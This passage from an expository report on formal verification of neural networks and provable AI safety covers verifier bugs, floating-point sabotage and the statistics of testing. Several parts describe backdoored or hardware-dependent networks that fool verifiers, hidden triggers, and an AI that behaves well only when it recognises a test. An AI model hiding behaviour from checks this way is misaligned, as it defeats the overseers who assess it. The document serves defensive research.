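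Benchmarks with known answers can expose such errors. SAT ReLU contains 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, each rewritten as a network as described earlier. A verifier is wrong if it claims that no input satisfies one of the 50 solvable formulas. However, these networks have a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so they cannot reveal mistakes in the verifier's code for other kinds of layers.

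SoundnessBench covers more kinds of layers. Zhou and colleagues built each of its original 26 networks as follows:

1. They generated 20 random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers each and gave every input one of two labels at random.
2. For ten of these inputs, they chose a point near the edge of the permitted region and assigned it the wrong label.
3. They trained the network to get these planted points slightly wrong, while adversarial training removed other counterexamples. They kept the errors small because attacks easily find large ones.
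4. They attacked the finished network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second set of attacks. They discarded any planted counterexample that did not stay hidden.

Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained. The other ten inputs for each network have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. In the two networks Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, a planted point was on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input. The permitted changes were 0.2 and 0.5, so the attacks were searching for very small regions.

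The benchmark exposed false proofs by three of the four verifiers tested. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same error in how they handled average pooling, a layer that slides a small window across a picture and averages the values inside it. Both relied on the auto_LiRPA library, whose code treated the window as always moving by its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the library calculated wrong bounds without warning. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Two verifiers that share a library can share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

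The third was Marabou's 2023 version, which reported up to 100% of the false properties as proved on some networks. Its developers suspect that its connection to the commercial solver Gurobi caused the errors, but the exact cause is still unknown.

The 2026 competition used a new version of the benchmark, with 60 properties to check across two networks. Five tools proved the same 14 properties. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 others, vibecheck to 39 and PyRAT to 7. Some tools can now find deliberately hidden counterexamples, which makes the benchmark less useful for detecting false proofs. The organisers do not yet score tools against known answers but plan to explore doing so.

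ACT includes a check that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the results lie within its calculated bounds. A result outside them reveals a bug, but agreement on a sample does not prove that the bounds are right. ACT still received ten penalties, so such a check does not prevent every wrong answer.

### Proofs that another program can check

A *proof certificate* removes the need to trust the verifier. The verifier records its reasoning, and a much simpler program checks each step. For the two-neuron network used earlier to explain proof methods, a certificate that y never exceeds 2.5 needs three entries:

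| Branch | What is known about y | Inequalities to add |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | half of x₁ ≤ 1 and half of −x₂ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ | twice x₁ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2 |

The verifier had to search for these branches and multipliers, but the checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case, each formula for y is right, and the sums are correct. The checker can use exact fractions and be short enough for people to inspect or even prove correct.

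The main drawback of certificates is their size for hard proofs. They are also still a research technique. NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for producing and checking them, but Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods work only with particular verifiers. Another option is to prove the verifier's own code correct. This is easier for simple methods, such as certificates based on Lipschitz constants, than for a branch-and-bound tool that runs on GPUs.

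### Proved with exact numbers, run with rounded ones

Even a perfectly checked certificate usually describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round. The common 32-bit format stores 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218 but not the number between them. This has two consequences:

- With 32-bit numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0. With 64-bit numbers, the answer is 1.
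- The order also matters. With 32-bit numbers, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1.

Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and a GPU may change the order from one run to the next. The output of a neuron that adds these three numbers can therefore reveal what kind of computer it is running on.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They considered one attacker who can choose only the inputs to a fixed network and another who can also design the network. For the first attacker, they constructed images that the network misclassifies despite the guarantee.

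Szász and colleagues went further and built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer. They started with a classifier for handwritten digits and added detector neurons that swap the labels when a calculation comes out differently. One version classified 98.11% of the test pictures correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another reacted to the order of addition, and even the number of pictures processed together could change its behaviour:

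| Software and processor | Accuracy, one picture at a time | Accuracy, ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

All eight verifiers in the study detected the hidden behaviour of the network in this table, but they all missed two other versions. The first depends on whether the computer uses 32- or 64-bit precision. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers calculates the detector's output as exactly 1, so its bounds are right for the network in exact arithmetic but exclude the 0 that a 32-bit computer gets. The second version reacts only to a few rare orders of addition, and it never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried.

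These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so it matters mostly for inputs close to a decision boundary. The attack is more worrying for an assessor who receives a network from a supplier with a reason to deceive them.

One remedy is to verify the calculation exactly as the deployed computer performs it. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds cover the computer's actual output if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations. This requires the computer to always calculate in the same order, which may slow down a GPU. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst one, a problem the researchers suspect is NP-hard.

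A cruder method covers every order of addition. When a computer adds n ordinary 32-bit numbers, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the detector neuron, this bound is about 4. A verifier that widened its bounds by that much would return "unknown" instead of reporting a false proof. However, the extra width accumulates over the layers and makes true properties harder to prove. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

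Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. It stores each number as a whole multiple of a small unit, and whole numbers have the same sum in any order, as long as the total fits into memory. Networks that use such numbers are called *quantised*. Jia and Rinard suggest using them, as do Szász and colleagues. The proof must then describe the quantised network, and the verifier must account for the small jump at every rounding step. SMT solvers can represent these steps exactly but may again need exponential time.

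Verification of quantised networks is less mature than verification of ordinary ReLU networks. Every tool in the competition failed on the traffic-sign classifiers, in which most weights can only be 1 or −1. But these failures are only weak evidence about the tools, because most of the properties being checked are false.

PyRAT's developers claim that its results remain sound despite rounding, but they limit this claim to CPUs. In 2026 they entered PyRAT on a machine with a GPU.

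### When is a counterexample close enough?

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. The two-neuron network never outputs more than 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the property y ≤ 2 is true. Suppose a tool reports x₁ = 1.000001 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample. The output is 2.000002, which is above the limit of 2, but x₁ is one millionth outside the permitted range. If the judges tolerate errors of that size, they will accept the counterexample and mark a correct proof as wrong.

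Earlier competitions allowed a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that the tolerance changes the question, because a property can hold for every permitted input and still fail just outside the permitted range.

The organisers changed the rule for 2026. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly violates the property, they accept the counterexample and penalise any tool that reported a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the input still gets full points, but no other tool loses points. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers in a borderline case and both score points.

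That rule is sensible for a competition, but an assessor needs one answer. A developer can avoid the problem by proving a stricter bound than the system needs, such as y ≤ 1.99 instead of y ≤ 2, with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

### Proving the wrong thing

Local robustness limits how much each pixel may change, which describes most real-world changes poorly. If a camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, the pixels beside a sharp black-and-white edge change by the full brightness range. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 does not cover this shift, although people would hardly notice it.

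In another example, a simple model of light fog replaces a tenth of every pixel's brightness with pale grey. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the grey is 0.8, a black pixel rises to 0.08, or about 20/255. Proving robustness to every change of that size would be much harder than at 8/255, and most of the changes covered would be unrelated to fog.

A *semantic specification* describes the change itself. If t is the density of the fog, each pixel x becomes (1 − t)x + 0.8t, and the verifier checks every t from 0 to 0.1. The picture stays fixed, so the verifier has one varying input instead of thousands and can easily split its range into smaller intervals. But real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, and a proof based on this formula would not cover that.

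For changes that are hard to write as a formula, researchers can train a second network to produce them. Two of the competition's benchmarks work this way:

- In one, a generator slants handwritten digits and a classifier has to recognise them. Six tools settled all 72 questions, finding 64 properties true and eight false.
- In the other, a generator draws a car at a given distance and a second network estimates that distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and two tools settled 20 of the 21 questions.

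These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that those images resemble what a real camera would see. Semantic specifications are useful for research, but the competition's realistic camera example still allows only tiny movements.

A specification can also be too weak. The competition's object-detection benchmark uses a network that proposes 845 boxes for each picture. The network passes if at least one box still identifies the right object after the picture changes. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 questions, but the proofs do not rule out false detections in the other boxes. In a car, falsely detecting a pedestrian could cause dangerous braking.

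The opposite error is to write a property so strict that harmless behaviour counts as a violation. The ACAS Xu property that failed on 35 networks was one example. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens with images. Some handwritten digits are ambiguous, and a small change can make a 0 look as much like a 6 as a 0, so an expert might not object if the network answers 6.

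The researchers used α,β-CROWN to find counterexamples and replaced the expert with a panel of other classifiers, nine for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted a label as acceptable if about 30% of the panel produced it. For one digit classifier, the network's answer met this threshold in 48 of 695 counterexamples. The researchers checked all 695 by hand and changed the panel's result in 57 cases, which left 79 harmless counterexamples, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its own counts.) For one CIFAR-10 classifier, 35 of 615 were harmless, or 5.7%. Most violations in these tests were real mistakes, so developers should examine each counterexample before dismissing it.

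Afzal and colleagues also tried a specification that accepts any label the panel gives the original picture. In six tests on digit classifiers, it raised the number of proofs from 1,572 to 1,682. This remedy takes little effort, but the panel may make the same mistakes as the network being verified, especially if all the networks were trained on the same pictures.

### Changes after the proof

A proof applies to one set of weights. Suppose the four weights in the first layer of the two-neuron network were 0.96 or −0.96 instead of 1 or −1. The output would then never exceed 1.92, so a verifier could prove y ≤ 1.95. If a developer compresses the network by storing the weights in steps of one-eighth, these four weights round to 1 or −1. The output can now reach 2, so the property is false. Retraining can also make the property false, even if it improves the network's accuracy.

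The simplest remedy is to verify the final version and check that the deployed file is identical to the verified one. Comparing the files takes almost no time, but repeating a full set of proofs for an image classifier can take days.

Developers who expect frequent changes have two other options, both at the research stage. NNV's latest version can account for small changes to the weights as well as the inputs, so one proof can cover many similar networks. This makes the bounds looser, because more numbers can vary. *Proof transfer* reuses parts of one network's proof to verify approximate versions of that network faster.

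A verified network can also fail when an input falls outside the range the proof assumes. If a proof assumes that another aircraft is between 2 and 10 kilometres away, it guarantees nothing at 1 kilometre. A *runtime monitor* checks every input against these assumptions before the system relies on the network's answer. For a network with five inputs, this takes at most ten comparisons, two for each input, and ordinary software can do them.

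Monitors are much less useful for local robustness. If a developer has verified small neighbourhoods around 100 test pictures, almost every new photograph will fall outside all of them, and the monitor will reject it. A network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant avoids this problem, because calculating a new certificate for each photograph takes little computation. The certificate would show that small changes to the photograph cannot alter the label, but it would not show that the label is right.

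A monitor cannot recognise every faulty sensor. A distance sensor stuck at 5 kilometres keeps sending an acceptable reading while another aircraft comes closer. Comparing it with a second sensor can reveal the fault, but this requires extra hardware and causes some false alarms. The system also needs a safe way to continue when the monitor rejects an input, and a proof about the network alone cannot provide one.

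## Could a whole AI system be proved safe?

Nobody has yet proved that a whole AI system is safe in the physical world, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes in detail how it could be done. The guarantee would cover a system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex.

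### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposed guarantee has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically what would happen as a result of anything the AI does.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. Every minute it pumps in between 0 and 10 litres, and people draw out between 0 and 6. The specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, the new level equals the old level plus the water pumped in minus the water drawn out. The model allows for any draw between 0 and 6 litres rather than predicting the amount.

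A small program, the gate, blocks any command to pump water if the current level plus the water to be pumped would exceed 100 litres. If the level starts at or below 100 litres, it will still be at or below 100 a minute later, because the gate limits the water added and drawing water only lowers the level. The same argument covers every later minute. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the AI could be a neural network of any size.

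Dalrymple and colleagues set three conditions for such a guarantee. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable (they rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10). The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. For example, a model of a person could list everything that person might do instead of predicting what they will do.

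### The argument against relying on tests

A tester who finds no unsafe behaviour may simply have missed it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. At the extreme, somebody could plant a trigger that is as hard to find as a cryptographic key.

Test results are also a reliable guide to the future only if conditions stay similar to those in the tests. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably low, but that rate could rise if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. If an AI system could recognise tests and behaved well only during them, its results would be no evidence that it is safe in use.

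Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the use of theory more strongly than the use of proof, because bridge engineers calculate loads, add safety margins and inspect the result. A world model also needs assumptions, but its advantage over a set of tests is that they are written down, so a regulator can challenge them one by one.

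### From code translation to the climate

The proposal includes eight sketches of possible applications, four of which appear in the table.

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from C to Rust | the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw | permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Driving a car | a ranked set of rules, with a smaller core set for a backup system | other road users, the weather and the rest of the car |
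| Screening and making DNA | refuse sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals | how molecular structure relates to disease |
| Stabilising the climate | the climate stays stable and ecosystems stay healthy | how the climate responds to each intervention |

The first needs no physics, and the last would need far better climate models than anyone has.

Dalrymple and colleagues also list simpler targets that they consider achievable soon. One is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Another is an AI chip that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time, or that someone can switch off remotely. These are examples of *provably compliant hardware*, which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed in 2023. In their proposal, engineers start with simple parts such as sensors and memory chips, each with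 a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and will reveal a failure or tampering. They then build larger systems from these parts and derive each system's proof from the proofs of its components.

The proofs cover the physical level because attackers have broken into verified systems through the hardware. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the software stored there. A Rowhammer attack, for example, violates this assumption by accessing some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which the attacking program has no permission to change.

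### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The most basic objection is that a proof applies to a symbolic description of a system, not to the physical system itself. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their results covered bugs in the code, but not problems caused by the parachute, dust or a faulty transistor. The tank example has the same weakness, because rain could get in and make the tank overflow.

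Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take the model's own unreliability into account. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A guarantee proved for n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million:

- over 1,000 steps, the probability is 0.999
- over 100,000 steps, it is 0.905
- over a million steps, it is 0.368.

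A controller that issues ten commands per second reaches a million steps in about 28 hours. To keep the guarantee at 99% for that long, ε would have to be about one in 100 million.

The formula also requires the chance of an error at each step to be at most ε *given that no error has happened so far*. A low error rate at each step taken separately is not enough. If ε were one in a million and errors were spread evenly across the steps, every step could meet the limit even though every run of a million steps contained exactly one error.

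No proof can supply the value of ε, so somebody has to measure it by comparing the model with the world. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million steps without an error, or almost a year at ten steps per second. A guarantee about the physical world therefore still depends on testing, although it is now the model that people test. The result may be too pessimistic, since a wrong prediction doesn't always cause harm. It may also be too optimistic, because an AI that searches for plans that look good in the model will tend to find the places where the model is wrong.

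Two of the other replies are less convincing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world. That is true, but it does not make those beliefs accurate. They also argue that if an AI is dangerous because its complicated plans reliably work, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

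Their practical suggestions are stronger. A runtime monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. Developers can also limit each guarantee to a short period, after which the system stops unless they verify it again. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't reduce the total risk unless developers also use the pauses to correct the model. The probability that twenty-eight one-hour guarantees in a row all hold is still about 0.37.

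### Unknown starting conditions

Even with a perfect set of physical laws, a verifier can't predict anything without a description of the starting state. To calculate what a new virus would do to a person, the verifier would need to know the state of that person's body in enormous detail. In 2024 scientists published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, that took up 1.4 petabytes.

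Dalrymple and colleagues accept this point. They write that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing generously for what remains unknown. This works for the tank, where the gate can allow for a sensor error of up to 2 litres by blocking any pumping that would take the reading above 98. But the range of possible states of a human body is so wide that a cautious verifier would probably reject almost every new molecule, including harmless ones.

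It is better to try to prove a narrower property. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens, for example, does not require a model of the human body. The guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and a capable AI might help someone design one.

### Can harm be defined?

A specification has to define in advance what counts as harmful, including in all the cases where that depends on context. A stretch of DNA can cause harm as part of a virus, or because someone inserts it into a human cell. A genuine photograph can mislead people if it has a false caption. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on who reads it and what they do next.

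Developers could replace harm with something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this can fail under pressure. A substitute that matches harm in ordinary situations may stop matching it once an AI optimises for the substitute, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. They offer several ways to reduce the problem:

- Specify the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but a collision is easy to define.
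- Demand more than safety requires. A robot that stops whenever anything comes within a metre is safer, but also less useful.
- Learn the specification from human judgements. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even unlimited data usually fits several different sets of preferences.
- Use AI to propose specifications and find cases where two candidates disagree.

They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. That is only partly true, because a human tester can often recognise a harmful answer without a definition of harm. The first suggestion works well for machines that move things, but hardly at all for systems that mainly produce text.

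### Has anyone done it for a real machine?

Drones, self-driving cars and DNA synthesis machines are all in use, and none comes with a proof that it cannot cause harm. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so its absence suggests that producing one is very hard.

The nearest precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan discussed below, Nora Ammann recalls that the programme's formally verified software withstood sustained red-team attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But the proofs covered the software, so they didn't rule out physical accidents such as hitting a power line. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers already write adequate models by hand where the surroundings are known or controllable, as for some aircraft controllers. The cruise-control and drone proofs in the control-loop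 competition are of this kind, though they apply to equations that model the machines. The objection still holds for a complete physical system in ordinary use.

A buyer would also need to know that the proof describes the machine they received. That could mean inspecting every chip, and the user of an online chatbot cannot inspect anything. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will let parties who distrust each other check compliance, much as verification has helped nuclear treaties. Ammann considers matching proofs to systems an unsolved problem. One possible tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else.

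### Verified kernels and compilers

Formal proof has worked for conventional software, but it used to take a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes the two best-known examples. The first is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program may do. It has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that this code implements its specification has about 165,000 lines, or about 19 for every line of code. The second is CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine instructions without changing what the program does. The compiler has about 6,000 lines and its proof has about 32,000.

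Changes also took a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature, checking the kernel again took about a person-year. Donaldson also cites a study of large verification projects suggesting that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If so, a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long.

### A verified gate around an unverified model

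Verified software can limit what an unverified AI does. In the tank example, a verified kernel could ensure that commands reach the pump only through the gate, and the gate's proof ensures that no command causes an overflow. This holds even if the AI contains a hidden trigger or an attacker takes control of it.

However, the gate must always have a safe command available. Suppose the tank must also hold at least 20 litres for firefighting. The gate can maintain this level by increasing any pumping command that is too low, because the pump can add 10 litres a minute and people draw at most 6. If people could draw 12 litres a minute for long enough, no gate could keep 20 litres in the tank.

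Gates work well for actions whose effects a program can check, such as pump commands, payments below a limit or access to particular files. They are much less useful for advice, because the gate would have to predict what the reader will do with it.

Donaldson's current project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. This software has an unusually clear specification, because the model's weights and the preceding text determine the calculation for the next token. A proof would show that the server performs this calculation correctly. The project also aims to protect customers from one another. But even a fully verified server would deliver a harmful reply if the model's weights produced one.

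### How AI lowered the cost of proof

In Donaldson's experience, the best models of late 2025 were far better at formal proof than earlier ones. With their help, Donaldson proved a sizeable theorem in Lean without having used it before. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof. As with proof certificates for networks, nobody needs to trust the AI that finds the proof, because the proof itself is checked.

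A much larger example followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports. A Russian news item, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives more details of the method:

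1. Each library already had fuzz tests, which feed it huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes.
2. The system automatically turned each test into a formal claim that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the claim for Rocq, another proof assistant. The proof covered the compiled machine instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The proofs have about 180 million lines, over a thousand times as many as seL4's. A program with 18,000 instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines of proof. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

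Most of these proofs establish less than seL4's, because they show only that a program won't crash, and such a program can still give wrong answers. Claude also proved the stronger result that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard. Other groups are doing similar work. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

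The savings do not carry over to neural networks. A programmer usually has a reason to think the code works, and that reason can be written out as a proof, but nobody knows why a large trained network works. Donaldson suspects that AI is good at writing proofs about programs because this resembles programming. He doubts that it will change the limits of fully automatic verification, since a clever model cannot reduce the number of cases to check. The AI-written network verifier vibecheck, for example, proved no more than the best existing tool.

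### Cheap proofs and wrong specifications

A proof assistant cannot check whether a specification matches what people intended. Suppose an AI has to write a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would be useless, but a short, correct proof would show that it meets the specification. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

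Claude's work on the 123 libraries largely avoided this difficulty, because the existing tests supplied the specifications and "does not crash" means much the same for every library. Few other requirements are so uniform. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude to formalise some of the company's own code, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say that it does not yet answer the question "is this code correct?" They think the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

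In a physical system, a small error in the specification can remove all the protection. If an AI wrote the tank's specification as "the sensor reading never exceeds 100", a sensor stuck at 50 would satisfy it while the tank overflowed. Donaldson recommends reviewing and testing specifications more carefully than ever. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. People will have to check these, but there are far fewer of them than lines of proof.

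### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 proposal. The original plan had three strands: mathematical tools, AI systems that would use them, and applications. It was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. In April 2025 nine teams received funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

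Since then the programme has moved away from physical systems. Late in 2025 ARIA cancelled the strand for specialised AI and moved its £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of physical applications but let the first-phase projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In her revised plan of May 2026, she calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and makes cybersecurity the first area of application.

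ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight new cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Keystone is one of them. The projects will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's newsletter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can adjust their goals as AI improves.

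The published results for physical systems are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. ARIA describes no guarantee for a physical system in operation. It attributes its change of course to the speed of AI progress, so the cancellations are not evidence that such guarantees are impossible, but a large planned test of the idea will not take place. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to open another call for applications that year.

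## What does a test campaign that finds no failure show?

If a test campaign finds no failure, the failure rate is probably below about three divided by the number of tests, provided that the tests are independent and drawn from real use. Three thousand tests without a failure therefore support a rate below about one in a thousand. More tests lower this limit but never bring it to zero. With language models, it is harder to make the tests independent and draw them from real use than to run enough of them.

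### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a system fails on a random request with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, a tester can reject every value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

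The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99.9% confidence it becomes 6.9.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99.9% confidence | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.9 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion | 1 |

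The 95% refers to how often the method gives a correct limit. If 20 teams each ran 3,000 tests on a system with a true failure rate of exactly one in a thousand requests, about one team would see no failure and wrongly conclude that the rate is lower. A single failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once every 86 seconds. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure a day takes 3 billion tests without a failure. The service handles that many requests in three days, so a large developer could run them. Judging the replies is harder. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and if it overlooks one kind of failure completely, the tests set no limit on that kind. A judge that wrongly flags one good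 reply in 1,000 would also raise 3 million false alarms.

### Testing very reliable software

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago, because civil airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a figure by running the software. Their example system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

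Fixing bugs as they are found does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Systems that act rarely are much easier to test. If the same requirement applied to a system with one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would drop to 1.3 years.

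Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

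t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, but the chance of another million is only 0.1%. By the same formula, after 3 million tests without a failure, the chance of getting through a day of a billion requests without one is about 0.3%.

Prior knowledge improves these odds. In a simple version of the model, it counts as b extra hours of clean operation, so the probability becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). After only 1,000 clean hours of testing, an even chance of a million more requires b to be 999,000, so almost all of the confidence comes from the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether evidence such as good engineering practice, a developer's record and formal proofs could justify such a strong belief, and concluded that even a combination of these would usually fall far short.

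In a short follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held this view but denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made very large simulated campaigns feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. Large-scale testing of large language models now raises much the same doubt.

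### How prior evidence reduces the number of tests

Few assessors could justify a specific value for b. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they need to state only beliefs that they can support. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the method then finds the least favourable result that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs could give.

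Suppose a proof has made an assessor 90% sure that a controller has no fault that could cause a forbidden command. The assessor has no opinion about how often the controller would fail if it did have one. The claim is that it fails less than once in a million commands. The least favourable assumption is that a faulty controller fails very slightly more often than that, because this makes the claim false while leaving the fault as hard as possible to detect. If c is the prior confidence and p is one in a million, the confidence after n clean tests is at least

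c/(c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ).

| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | none |

A prior confidence of 50% gives almost the same number of tests as the simple formula, and a prior confidence of 90% reduces that number by three-quarters. At 95% the assessor needs no tests, so the conclusion depends on the prior being right.

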